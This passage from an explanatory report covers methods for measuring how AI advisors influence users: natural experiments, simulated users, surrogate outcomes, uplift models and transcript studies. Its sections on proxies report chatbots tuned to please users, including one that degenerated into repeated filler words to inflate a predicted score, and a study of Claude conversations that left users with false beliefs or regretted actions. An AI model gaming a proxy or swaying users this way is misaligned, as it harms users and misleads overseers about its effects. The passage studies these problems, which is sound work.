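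Chance assignment helps because strict and lenient judges see the same mix of people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 14% of the people released by judges with an 80% release rate go on to commit misconduct, compared with 15% for judges with a 90% release rate. Extending this trend in a straight line suggests a rate of 16% for a judge who released everyone. In the real data, this method gave a rate of 14.7% for all defendants. Angelova and colleagues then repeated it for defendants below each of several score cut-offs to estimate how the algorithm would have done at different release rates.

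On average, the judges' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's at the same release rate (standard error 0.5). An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. A judge's performance in earlier cases helped to predict performance in later ones, so the differences between judges weren't just luck.

This result depended heavily on the rota. Without it, and with no assumptions about the people judges detained, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the worst about everyone beyond that point, the share was still at least 87%.

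The estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. It depends on the 14.7% figure, which has a standard error of one point and is only 1.2 points below the 15.9% misconduct rate among the people judges released.

The study doesn't show whether the advice helped, because every judge had it. It also doesn't contradict the Dane County trial, in which the algorithm alone would have set needless bail more often than the judge. The study compares judge and algorithm at the same release rate, which removes any disadvantage the algorithm has from being too harsh.

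The same approach could work for a helpline where staff can override an AI's draft advice and calls go to whoever is free. The approach would need many staff who override drafts at different rates, and callers who can't choose whom they speak to.

### How large the errors have been

Researchers can test methods for non-random data in cases where an experiment has already measured the effect. Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 with a US job-training programme that had admitted people at random. He kept the trained group but replaced the experiment's control group with people from national surveys, then applied the standard adjustments of the time. Many of them failed to recover the known effect.

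In *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, Imbens and Xu (2024) repeated the exercise with modern methods, mainly on a widely used subset of LaLonde's data with 185 men who received training.

| Comparison group | Effect on annual earnings, unadjusted | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment's own control group | +$1,794 | – |
| Current Population Survey | −$8,497 | All positive, several close to $1,794 |
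| Panel Study of Income Dynamics | −$15,204 | From $4 to $2,420 |

The unadjusted estimates were wrong by about $10,000 and $17,000, largely because the people in the surveys had earned roughly ten times as much as the trained men before the programme. Adjustment removed most of this error.

The close matches may be partly luck. Imbens and Xu also ran a *placebo test*, in which they estimated the programme's effect on earnings in 1975, before the training began, when the true effect must be zero. The estimate using the experiment's own control group was close to zero. With the survey groups, every method gave a large negative estimate, so the trained men probably differed from those groups in ways that the remaining data didn't capture. For the larger group of men in LaLonde's original study, most of the adjusted estimates were negative, while the experimental estimate was a gain of $886.

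Effects on particular kinds of people were even harder to estimate accurately. The experiment's estimates for different kinds of trained men ranged from −$236 to $3,817. Estimates that used the Current Population Survey as the comparison group ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102.

Yang and colleagues tried their weighting method on the same men, using the Panel Study as the log. The method gave the unadjusted survey data a weight at or near zero and the adjusted data an average weight of 0.77. It can therefore detect when a comparison is wrong by thousands of dollars, but an experiment with a few hundred people is too small to reveal a small bias.

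A company could run its own placebo test by estimating the "effect" of its advice on doctor's visits in the month before the conversation. If the advised users had already been going more often than apparently similar users who weren't advised, the log is missing an important difference between the two groups.

Online advertising provides a larger test. It is also closer to an AI advisor, because an algorithm decides who sees each advertisement. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) compares 663 experiments at Facebook with estimates from non-random data. The data included over 5,000 facts about each user, far more than most companies could adjust for. The paper measures *lift*, the percentage by which an advertisement raises an outcome.

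| Stage of the outcome on the way to a purchase | Median true lift | Median error of the estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 28% | 115 |
| Middle | 19% | 107 |
| Late | 6% | 62 |

An error of 62 percentage points could turn a true lift of 6% into an estimate of 68%. Gordon and colleagues conclude that such methods, even with thousands of facts about each user, may not work until platforms also record details of the auctions that determine which advertisement each user sees.

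Jin and Syrgkanis leave to future work the equivalent test for AI systems, which would use real logs alongside a live randomised trial. When an assistant chooses its own advice, the company can at least save the model's entire input, which is the counterpart of recording the auction. But the company may be unable to record users' reasons when they choose the model themselves.

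## Using simulated users and proxy measures

A company about to launch its first health assistant has no past conversations to reweight, and a trial would expose real patients to advice that may be bad. It could instead have a language model simulate the patients and test their responses to any advice, thousands of times a day.

A simulated user, like the outcome model in a doubly robust estimate, predicts how people respond. But if nobody has used the assistant, there are no logged outcomes to correct that prediction, so any error in the simulator carries over into the estimate.

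### Why matching past conversations is not enough

A simulator used to compare two assistants must correctly predict how people's responses change when the advice changes. It can reproduce old conversations perfectly and still get this wrong. Suppose the log of 1,000 users from the first example had left out severity. A simulator trained on it would predict that 79% of users book after "see a doctor" and 26% after "wait", which matches the log exactly. It would then predict a 79% booking rate for an assistant that tells everyone to see a doctor, but the true rate is 66%.

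Simulated users tend to be easier to help than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely frustrated or ambiguous, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

Simulated users can differ greatly from real people in how they respond to health advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do. People who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, while simulated users did so in 60.7%. The simulated results also varied less and only weakly predicted the human ones. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left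 out important information. A simulated patient who reports every symptom would hide that problem. Newer models may imitate patients better than the 2024 models in this study, but a company would have to test that.

*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) tested whether models could reproduce an experiment on trust in AI, in which people saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The most accurate model was off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of how reliance differed between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were off by 8.3 points. An assumption of no difference would have been off by only 4.6 points, and a repeat of the human experiment by about 3.5 points. The study used a single experiment and fairly small open models, so larger models might do better.

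The evidence is more favourable for ranking assistants. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), which covers maths tutoring and document writing, simulators with a profile of each user rated assistants much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.7 (1 would mean the same order). This agreement is useful for choosing which assistants to test further, but it doesn't show that the simulators can predict what users will do.

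### Testing a simulator on an unfamiliar assistant

A better test is to train the simulator on conversations with one assistant and see whether it predicts how people respond to another. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected 4,146 shopping conversations in which people were randomly assigned a helpful assistant or a deliberately confusing one. They trained simulators only on conversations with the helpful assistant, then had the simulators talk to the confusing one.

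When the assistant was bad, simulators that had learned from real conversations expressed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. A simulator given only written instructions adapted less realistically. A trained detector could still identify nearly all the simulated conversations as fake, including those from the simulators that adapted well. A simulator can therefore respond realistically to a change without sounding human, and the realistic response matters more here. The test covered only one kind of bad assistant.

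Testing a simulated user with one unfamiliar assistant may not be enough. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), a simulator completed 62.8% of its tasks with an assistant that reported only success or failure, and 92.8% with one that restated the action it had just tried. The simulator had been losing track of its own earlier requests. A company comparing these assistants could have mistaken this flaw in the simulator for a 30-point difference in the assistants' quality.

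Companies with records from only one assistant can test a user simulator on the moments when users objected to something the assistant did. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) replays recorded coding sessions with one agent that repeats the action the user objected to and another that avoids it. If the simulator is faithful, the simulated user should have less trouble with the second agent. Because there is no record of how the real user would have replied to a different agent, the test checks only one change, whose effect is fairly predictable.

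### Labels from finished conversations

Testers often want to simulate a particular kind of user, such as one who gets frustrated. They usually have a model label finished conversations, then train the simulator to write user messages that fit the label. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that this biases the simulator if the label depends on what the assistant did.

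Suppose a shopping assistant recommends one of two items at random. Users buy the better item 80% of the time when it is recommended and the worse one 20% of the time, so half of all conversations end in a purchase. A user simulator trained with the labels "buys" and "doesn't buy" is given the label "buys" at the start of half its conversations, and in those it buys. If a new assistant always recommends the better item, real users will buy 80% of the time, but simulated users will still buy 50% of the time because the label determines the outcome before the assistant replies.

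For a given label, each reply from the assistant distorts the simulation by a factor:

probability of the label before the reply ÷ probability of the label after it

Both probabilities come from the old assistant's conversations. Here the factor is 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, and 0.625 × 80% = 50%. The factors multiply over several turns, so the weights that correct the simulated conversations can become very large when conversations are long.

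Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest describing users only by facts fixed before the conversation, such as what they came to buy. The simulator can also predict the user's current mood before each message, using only the conversation so far. If the tester has the new assistant's instructions, the simulator can use those too. To simulate an impatient user, the tester sets a starting mood and a rule for how quickly it worsens, and whether the user becomes frustrated then depends on the assistant.

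Personality traits inferred from a finished conversation also need care. A user may seem "bad with technology" because the assistant was confusing.

The researchers tried this on four shopping assistants that were not part of the simulator's training. The table gives the share of conversations in which the user became frustrated.

| Assistant | Real users | Simulator told "ends frustrated" | Mood rule, average patience | Mood rule, low patience |
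|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry expert | 13.4% | 77.4% | 14.8% | 38.6% |
| Terse matchmaker | 11.9% | 75.6% | 16.6% | 32.4% |
| Distracted enthusiast | 8.9% | 75.2% | 11.0% | 14.6% |
| Sympathetic listener | 8.1% | 78.0% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

All four assistants look equally bad with the label. The mood rule with average patience gives rates close to those of real users. The low-patience column is the most useful for a stress test, but there are no figures for impatient real users to compare it with.

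Results on a collection of general chatbot conversations were more mixed. Real users sent 4.3 messages on average, the simulator with labels sent 7.4, and the one that predicted the user's state turn by turn sent 4.8. But real users refined their requests step by step in 48% of conversations, compared with 29% and 30% for the two simulators. Tennenholtz and colleagues' method seems to have fixed the length of the conversations more than their content, although they write that it resolves such distortions. None of these tests measured a decision made after the conversation.

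### Simulating an agent's environment

Some AI agents act on websites or other software, so testing a new agent without risk requires simulating that software. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, trained a model on logs to predict what an agent would see after each action. The new agent chooses an action, the model generates what the agent sees next, and this repeats until the task ends. The model also predicts the agent's score.

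Over six tests, the predicted order of the agents had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with their real order. The best of the standard methods, a form of importance weighting, averaged 0.48. But in five of the tests, the agents being ranked were five versions of a single agent, differing only in how often they acted at random, from never to always. Ranking such versions is much easier than choosing between two good agents.

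Liu and colleagues establish that the order of the predicted scores is accurate, but not that the scores themselves are. They also note that errors can build up from step to step. A model with a 95% chance of getting each step right would get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time.

### When an early measure stands in for a later one

Trials with real users have a related problem when the outcome takes months to appear. Experimenters then often use a *surrogate*, an early or easily collected measure that stands in for the later outcome.

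Suppose a company wants to know whether new wording gets more users to see a doctor within six months, but its experiment lasts only a week, so the company records who clicks a booking link. In past data, 70% of users who clicked saw a doctor within six months, and so did 20% of those who didn't. The new wording raises clicks from 30% to 40%. The predicted share who see a doctor therefore rises from 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 20% = 35% to 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%.

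This works only if the wording affects visits solely by changing who clicks. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) gives the general condition that the short-term measures must carry all of the treatment's long-term effect. If the new wording is pushy and only 55% of the people who click go through with the visit, the true visit rate is 0.4 × 55% + 0.6 × 20% = 34%. Visits have then fallen by one point even though clicks have risen by ten, a reversal statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*.

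The link between clicks and visits must also be causal. If the people who click already plan to see a doctor, a larger button could attract more clicks without adding any visits. The link must also be the same in the new experiment as in the old data. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) warns that a version of the first condition can't be tested in practice, and *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) says such assumptions may fail in many common experiments.

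Surrogates often work anyway. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, who largely agreed that effects seldom change direction over time. In 200 Netflix experiments, the results at two weeks and two months would have led to the same launch decision 95% of the time. An early measurement of the outcome itself, such as visits in the first week, is often hard to improve on as a surrogate.

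The exceptions tend to involve quality, which is worrying for an advisor. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse, people put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually came back less often. Facebook removed some of its penalties on clickbait and other low-quality posts for a random group of users. Those users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years.

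### Pleasing users without helping them

A health assistant that tells seriously ill people they are probably fine may get good ratings and keep them away from a doctor. A company that used satisfaction as its proxy would then choose the more harmful advice.

In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with simulated users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot. When the chatbot favoured replies that users would agree with, the predicted share of users who would return rose by 1.5 percentage points and signs of distress fell by 2.9, but users also wrote 2.4 fewer words per message. Zhu and colleagues conclude that users were disclosing less rather than feeling better.

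Training a model to score well on a predictor can increase the effect of the predictor's mistakes. One version of the chatbot raised predicted returns by seven points, but its replies had become a single filler word repeated over and over. A company that chooses a candidate by score alone may choose the one whose score is most inflated by the predictor's mistakes.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the simulation with 43 pairs of strategies from 16 live experiments. It correctly predicted the direction of the change in returns for 65% of pairs, which could be chance. Agreement was 72% among the 32 pairs where the simulated change was statistically significant, which a company could identify before a live test. It was 86% among the 14 pairs where the live change was also significant, but that is known only after the test.

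They then tested one new version live, with about 6,700 users in each group. The share who returned within a week rose by 2.6 percentage points. Users also agreed with the chatbot more often, by 1.5 points, which the simulation had not predicted. Simulated users had agreed less often after training, or about as often as before. The live version used a different underlying model, so this isn't a direct test of the simulator.

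### A check against 27 live experiments

*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger check from Meta. Each candidate assistant replied to 4,832 saved conversations. A classifier trained on past logs estimated how likely each user would be to return within six hours. The full measure combined this score with other facts about the candidate to predict how engagement would change over a week.

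The researchers compared predictions with results for 489 pairs of assistants from 27 randomised experiments. The strongest evidence comes from the last eight experiments, which ran after the researchers had finalised the formula. In these experiments, the live tests found a significant change in 68 of 113 pairs. The table shows how often each method predicted a change and how often it was right.

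| Pairs | Classifier alone | Full measure |
|---|---|---|
| Different capability levels (35) | 32 predictions: 1 right, 31 in the wrong direction | 33 predictions: all right |
| Same capability level (78) | 40 predictions: 23 right, none in the wrong direction | 42 predictions: 25 right, none in the wrong direction |

The live tests didn't confirm the remaining predicted changes. The full measure detected 58 of the 68 real changes, and the classifier alone detected 24.

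The classifier had learned from past logs which replies preceded a user's return, and it favored the wrong model when the two models differed in capability. The full measure corrected this mainly by including which model belonged to the more capable class, which is sensible but doesn't require much understanding of users. Among models of the same class, the full measure was only slightly better than the classifier, and the difference could be due to chance. Most of the decisions Meta uses the measure for, such as choosing between versions of a system prompt, are these harder comparisons within a class.

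Li and colleagues recommend the measure for deciding which candidates to test first, not for deciding which to launch. They also stress that engagement isn't the same as welfare, since someone may return within six hours because the first answer was useless.

### Screening candidates before a trial

Simulators and proxies are most useful when a company has many candidate versions and can test only a few with real people. Simulations can also screen out the worst versions before anyone uses them. Zhu and colleagues chose not to deploy versions that seemed to encourage rumination or discourage disclosure, because of the risk to vulnerable users.

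A screen is more trustworthy if it has predicted the results of earlier randomised tests on similar candidates and for the same outcome. Success at predicting engagement is little evidence that a screen can predict whether people will see a doctor. A simulated result of "no effect" is also weak evidence that an advisor is harmless. In the Ash comparison, when the simulation showed no significant change, the direction of its estimate matched the live result no more often than chance.

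A trial is still necessary when the size of an effect matters, when the advisor is of a new kind, or when a wrong answer could seriously hurt people. If even a small trial would be too dangerous, a good simulated score doesn't make the advisor safe to launch.

Screening also creates a selective labels problem. If a company tests only the candidates that pass, it never learns how many good ones it rejected. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't show this. The company could find out by including a few randomly chosen rejects in its live tests, after people have checked that those rejects are safe to try.

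## Finding out who was swayed

An average effect of 30 points could mean that advice affects every kind of user similarly, or that it affects some kinds strongly and the rest not at all. A company that wants to send advice only where it helps needs to know which, and so does an overseer concerned about whom an advisor influences. A randomised experiment can show how the effect differs between groups of similar people, but for a single person it usually gives only a range of possibilities.

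### Three groups of users

*Uplift* is how much advice changes the probability that people of a given kind take an action. Suppose a company can send its users a message suggesting a blood-pressure check. It has 1,000 users of each of three kinds, and a randomised trial has shown how often each kind books a check with and without the message.

| Group | Book with message | Book without | Uplift (points) | Extra bookings per 1,000 |
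|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular patients | 70% | 68% | +2 | +20 |
| People who have put it off | 40% | 15% | +25 | +250 |
| People who dislike reminders | 20% | 30% | −10 | −100 |

Sending the message to everyone gains 170 bookings, while sending it only to the people who have put off booking gains 250 with a third of the messages. Adding the regular patients would raise the gain to 270 but take another 1,000 messages.

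A model that predicts who will book after a message would choose the regular patients first, because 70% of them do. But 68% of them book without it, so the message achieves very little there. The company needs a model of the difference, not of the action. (The same model could help a less scrupulous company find the users it can most easily exploit.)

*Who Benefits from Telemonitoring?* (2026) applies uplift models to a national programme of home blood-pressure monitoring. It uses the marketing names for four kinds of people, which are a simpler version of the response types described earlier. *Persuadables* act only if advised, *sure things* act either way, *lost causes* never act, and *sleeping dogs* act only if left alone. A group's uplift is its share of persuadables minus its share of sleeping dogs.

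### Four ways to estimate uplift

Real users don't come sorted into three labelled groups. A company may know dozens of facts about each user and must work out from trial data which facts matter. It can't train a model directly on past users' uplift, because nobody's uplift appears in the data. The methods below deal with this in different ways. The worked figures are for the people who have put off the check, half of whom got the message.

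The *two-model* method, or T-learner, trains one model to predict bookings among users who got the message and another among users who didn't, then subtracts the second prediction from the first. Here that gives 40% − 15% = 25 points. The weakness is that neither model is trained to estimate the difference itself. If the first model is two points too high for regular patients and the second is two points too low, the estimated uplift for those patients is six points instead of two.

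The *X-learner* starts with the same two models and uses them to fill in each user's missing decision. A user who got the message is assigned 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 if they booked and 0 − 0.15 = −0.15 if they didn't. Since 40% booked, these values average 0.4 × 0.85 − 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.25. For users who didn't get the message, the method subtracts what they did from 0.40, and the average is again 0.25. It then trains a new model for each group to predict these values from the facts about each user, and takes a weighted average of the two predictions. This is most useful when one arm of the trial is much larger than the other, because the weights can favour the predictions that rely on the larger arm's model.

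The *R-learner*, developed by Xinkun Nie and Stefan Wager, first predicts each user's booking without considering whether she got the message. For this group the prediction is 27.5%. It also predicts her chance of getting the message, which is 50%. It then looks for the uplift that best fits

booking − predicted booking ≈ uplift × (message − predicted chance of message)

where "booking" and "message" are each 1 or 0. Users who got the message booked 12.5 points more often than predicted, and for them the bracket is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The uplift is therefore 12.5 ÷ 0.5 = 25 points. Because the method first removes whatever predicts booking in general, it is less likely to mistake a high booking rate for a high uplift.

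A *causal forest* consists of many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits users into smaller groups. Each tree looks for the split with the largest difference in uplift, so here it would separate the people who have put off the check (+25 points) from everyone else (−4 points on average). An ordinary decision tree looks for the split that best separates people who book from people who don't. It would first split off the regular patients, 69% of whom book on average, and leave the other two groups together because their booking rates are similar (27.5% and 25%), even though they respond to the message in opposite ways. To avoid mistaking chance for a pattern, a causal forest uses some users to choose the splits and others to estimate the uplift in each group.

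### Testing a ranking with the Qini curve

A fresh randomised sample can show whether the predictions put people in a useful order, even though nobody can check them against a user's true uplift. The analyst ranks the new users by predicted uplift and takes, say, the top third. Some of these users got the message and some didn't, so the difference between their booking rates estimates the average uplift in that third. Multiplying this by the number of users in the third estimates the extra bookings from sending all of them the message. The analyst repeats this for increasingly large shares of the ranking. *Task-specific experimental design for treatment effect estimation* (2023) sets out these steps as an algorithm.

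The result is a *Qini curve*, which *Improving uplift model evaluation on RCT data* (2022) traces to a 2007 proposal by Radcliffe. For the 3,000 users, three different rankings would give these extra bookings:

| Share who get the message | Highest uplift first | Likeliest to book first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top third | 250 | 20 | 57 |
| Top two-thirds | 270 | 270 | 113 |
| Everyone | 170 | 170 | 170 |

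All three curves end at 170, because the order makes no difference once everyone gets the message. *Qini-based Uplift Regression* (2019) summarises a ranking by the area between its curve and the straight line for random order. In this example, the curve for the uplift ranking averages 117 bookings above the line. The second ranking starts with the wrong people, but its curve still averages 40 above the line because it leaves the people who dislike reminders until last. An analyst who can advise only a third of users should therefore look at the start of the curve as well as the total area.

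The test works for any score that ranks people. For example, *Causal Ordering Without Effect Estimation* (2022) applies it to scores that serve as proxies for the effect. But *Learning to rank for uplift modeling* (2020) points out that researchers have defined the curve in several ways, using absolute or relative numbers and ranking the two arms together or separately. Figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

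The curve can also be noisy. With half of the 3,000 users getting the message, the 250 extra bookings in the top third have a margin of error of about 53, and the 170 at the end of the curve have a margin of about 105. Two rankings whose curves differ by 20 bookings could easily come out in the opposite order in another sample.

### How often rankings hold up

The most direct evidence comes from medicine, and it is discouraging. Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, tested 17 methods on two large randomised trials of aspirin after a stroke, with 19,435 and 21,106 patients. They trained each method on two-thirds of the patients in a trial and tested it on the rest. One of their scores measures how well a method identifies which patients benefit more than others, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.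 These are results for death or dependency after six months in the first trial:

| Method | Patients used for training | New patients |
|---|---|---|
| Two-model, random forest | 0.972 | 0.491 |
| X-learner, random forest | 0.890 | 0.496 |
| Causal forest | 0.593 | 0.507 |
| Two-model, logistic regression | 0.541 | 0.502 |
| Bayesian causal forest | 0.524 | 0.524 |

On new patients, all 17 methods scored between 0.49 and 0.53. The two-model random forest seemed almost perfect on the patients it was trained on but was no better than guessing on new ones. Methods trained on one trial and tested on the other also failed. Yet even simple methods were good at predicting who would die or become dependent, so predicting an outcome accurately is no evidence that a model can predict uplift.

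It isn't clear how much of the failure was due to the methods. If aspirin helps most patients about equally, or if its benefit depends on something the trials didn't record, no method could have ranked the patients correctly. Chen and colleagues also simulated trials of 20,000 patients in which the effect did vary with recorded facts. Methods based on logistic regression estimated the effect accurately in these trials, because the simulated outcomes followed that kind of formula. The causal forest and the two-model random forest still did poorly.

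New methods often look better because researchers test them on benchmarks where there are differences in effect to find. *Rank-Learner* (2026) reports the best relative scores on two standard benchmarks, but for one of them it used only versions where the effect varied substantially. Although this is a sensible way to compare methods, it doesn't show how often real effects vary enough to rank.

None of this evidence concerns advice, and two trials of one drug aren't enough to estimate a general failure rate. People's reactions to advice may well vary more than their reactions to aspirin, which would make it easier to identify who was swayed. Still, a company that says it knows who responds to its advice should be able to show the uplift among its top-ranked users in a fresh randomised sample. The subgroup claims about the health coach with seven users were never tested this way.

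### What a trial can show about one person

We can know a group's uplift exactly and still not know how many of its members the advice swayed. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, imagines an experiment in which half of the users shown a website's old version click, and so do half of those shown the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have made half of all users start clicking and the other half stop. A flat stretch of a Qini curve is ambiguous in the same way, although *Who Benefits from Telemonitoring?* interprets it as a sign of patients whose outcome doesn't depend on the treatment.

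In the health example, 66% of users would book an appointment after "see a doctor" and 36% would book after "wait". How many would book *only* if told to see a doctor? At least 30%, since otherwise the booking rate couldn't rise by 30 points. To belong to this group, a user must book after "see a doctor", which 66% do, and not book after "wait", which 64% do. The group therefore can't exceed 64% of users. Both extremes fit the data perfectly:

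| Share of users who would book | Fewest persuaded | Most persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever they hear | 36% | 2% |
| Only after "see a doctor" | 30% | 64% |
| Only after "wait" | 0% | 34% |
| Never | 34% | 0% |

In each column, the first two rows add up to 66%, and the first and third add up to 36%.

Splitting users by severity narrows the range. Among mild users, 50% book after "see a doctor" and 80% don't book after "wait", so between 30% and 50% book only if told to see a doctor. Among severe users, 90% book after "see a doctor" and 40% don't book after "wait", so the range is 30% to 40%. For all users, the upper limit is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 40% = 46%, and the lower limit is still 30%. If nobody books only after "wait", as monotonicity requires, the share is exactly 30%.

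A larger trial of the same kind wouldn't help. With a million users, the analyst would know the two booking rates almost exactly, but those rates would still match both columns of the table. Telling the columns apart would require seeing how the same person responds to both pieces of advice on the same occasion. Kallus proves that limits calculated in this way are the tightest the data allow, and that they meet only in special cases. For example, if the company could identify a group in which nobody books after "wait", then everyone in it who books after "see a doctor" must have done so because of the advice. Collecting more facts about each user can therefore narrow the range, provided that those facts predict what people will do.

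The same reasoning gives a range for the chance that the advice changed what one user did. Suppose the woman with stomach pain had mild symptoms, heard "see a doctor" and booked. Of every 100 mild users who hear that advice, 50 book, and between 30 and 50 of them wouldn't have booked after "wait". If the company knows nothing else about her, the chance that the advice changed what she did is between 60% and 100%. For a severe user who heard the same advice and booked, it is between 33% and 44% (30 to 40 out of 90). The average effect is 30 points in both groups, but severe users who follow the advice are more likely than mild ones to be people who would have booked anyway.

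Splitting people into groups can also prove that advice deters some of them. In the blood-pressure example, the 1,000 people who dislike reminders book ten points less often when they get one, so at least 100 of them must be sleeping dogs and monotonicity must be false. The overall booking rate doesn't reveal this, because it rises by about six points, which is compatible with the message deterring nobody.

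Kallus found something similar in a French experiment on help for unemployed people. On average, slightly more people found work within six months with publicly run counselling than with private counselling. Without using any facts about the participants, he couldn't tell whether switching from private to public counselling would harm anyone. When he used those facts, the lower limit on the share of people harmed rose above zero, so some people must have been better off with the private service. The method can't identify them, but he suggests looking first at the kinds of people for whom the switch has a negative average effect.

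### Misleading people who were right

Advice can improve decisions on average and still mislead people who would have been right without it. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this *counterfactual harm*. They study systems that shorten a list of possible answers. For example, the system might narrow 16 possible categories for a blurry photograph to "cat" and "dog", and the person must then pick one of the two.

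Suppose someone working alone classifies 77 of 100 photographs correctly. The system's list leaves out the right answer for five photographs, three of which the person had classified correctly. The system would certainly cause harm in those three cases, because the person can no longer choose the right answer.

For the other 95 photographs, the right answer is still on the list, but the shorter list might lead the person to a different choice. Straitouri and colleagues assume that shortening the list in these cases never turns a right answer into a wrong one. They call this *counterfactual monotonicity*, which differs from monotonicity as defined above because it concerns the length of the list. If the assumption holds, the harm is exactly 3%, and a company can calculate this from people's unaided answers before anyone uses the system.

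No experiment can test that assumption, because it compares two responses by the same person to the same photograph. Experiments can test the weaker assumption that people are at least as accurate *on average* with a shorter list that includes the right answer. Working alone, the person made 21 errors on those 95 photographs, so the weaker assumption allows up to 21 errors with the system. All 21 could be on photographs the person had got right alone. Under the weaker assumption, the harm could therefore be anywhere from 3% to 24%. Straitouri and colleagues report that the gap between the two limits is often large in practice.

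The researchers applied the stronger assumption to two sets of data. In one, 145 people had given 32,431 answers classifying photographs without the system, and a statistical model predicted how they would have done with it. In the other, 2,751 people had given 194,407 answers while using shortened lists. Every system that removed any options caused some harm. On the blurriest photographs in the analysis, the versions that made people most accurate caused harm in more than 1% of cases, so keeping harm below 1% meant giving up some accuracy. On clearer photographs, the two aims hardly conflicted.

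The calculation doesn't carry over directly to a chatbot, because people can usually reject its advice. Someone who has the right answer can keep it even if the chatbot disagrees. The harm therefore depends on how often people switch to its wrong answers, which can't be learned from the answers they give unaided.

Several of the experiments described earlier came closer by asking people for an answer before showing them the advice. If someone answers correctly, reads the advice and switches to a wrong answer, the advice probably misled her, though she might have changed her answer on a second look anyway. A group that answers twice without advice would show how often that happens.

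### Looking for influence in transcripts

Some users say in a later message what they did and why. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched for such statements by having AI models classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from a week in December 2025. They were studying *disempowerment*, by which they mean that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, or with value judgements or actions that don't reflect the person's own values. They mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because transcripts rarely show what happened next, but they also counted cases in which it seemed to have happened.

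An action counted only if the user linked it to the AI *and* either expressed regret or said that it didn't reflect her own judgement. "I sent the email you wrote and it backfired" would qualify, but regret about a decision with no mention of the AI's role would not. Qualifying actions appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270. A false belief counted, with or without regret, if the user said that the conversation had convinced her of something false or that she had acted on it. These cases made up 0.048% of conversations, or about 720.

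Sharma and colleagues think both rates are probably lower bounds. Someone who acts on advice and regrets it may never return to say so, or may say so in a new conversation, which the study would have treated separately. Others don't realise anything is wrong. Most users who had adopted a false belief and acted on it still held it. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with signs of an adopted false belief.

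The rule for actions also leaves out everyone who is content with the result. That makes sense for a study of disempowerment, but it makes the 0.018% a poor measure of how often Claude changes what people do.

The health example shows how far such a count could be from the real number. Of the 440 users who were told "see a doctor", 348 booked and 216 would have booked anyway, so the advice made the difference for 132, assuming monotonicity. If one in ten of the 348 returned to the conversation and wrote "I booked because you told me to", the transcripts would contain about 35 such messages. Only about 13 of them would be correct if the users who were swayed were as likely to write one as those who would have booked anyway. The count would then miss 119 of the 132 people the advice swayed and wrongly include 22 others.

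It would also miss people who did nothing. By the same reasoning, 168 of the 560 users who were told to wait would have booked an appointment if told to see a doctor. They stayed at home because of what the assistant wrote, but they have no action to report.

A transcript count is not strictly a lower bound on influence, since some users may be wrong about why they acted. Someone who blames the AI for an angry message might have sent a similar one without it. Classification errors could also inflate the count, because cases are so rare. If the AI models wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, those errors would account for 150 of the 270 cases. Over 95% of the models' severity ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this check is too coarse to rule out such an error rate.

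Transcripts are more useful for deciding what to test. In one set of about 50 conversations, users sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted or coached them to write, and many regretted it immediately. A company could randomly assign users to have its assistant either draft such messages or help them write their own. A week later, it could ask everyone whether they had sent a message and whether they regretted it. The difference between the two groups' answers would include the effect on people who never thought to blame the AI.

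## Letting an advisor learn from its users' responses

In most experiments described so far, the chance of getting each piece of advice stayed the same from the first user to the last. A company may prefer a system that learns along the way, such as a *contextual bandit*, so that fewer people get the worse advice. A contextual bandit gives one piece of advice suited to the context, records what the user does, and updates its estimate of how well that advice works in that context. The response it is designed to increase, such as a booking or a thumbs-up, is its *reward*. Its *regret* is the reward it has missed by not giving everyone the best advice.

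An advisor earns the most reward now by giving the advice with the best record, but it can only find out whether that record is misleading by trying other advice. How it balances the two determines what anyone can later learn from its log.

### How the losing option runs out of data

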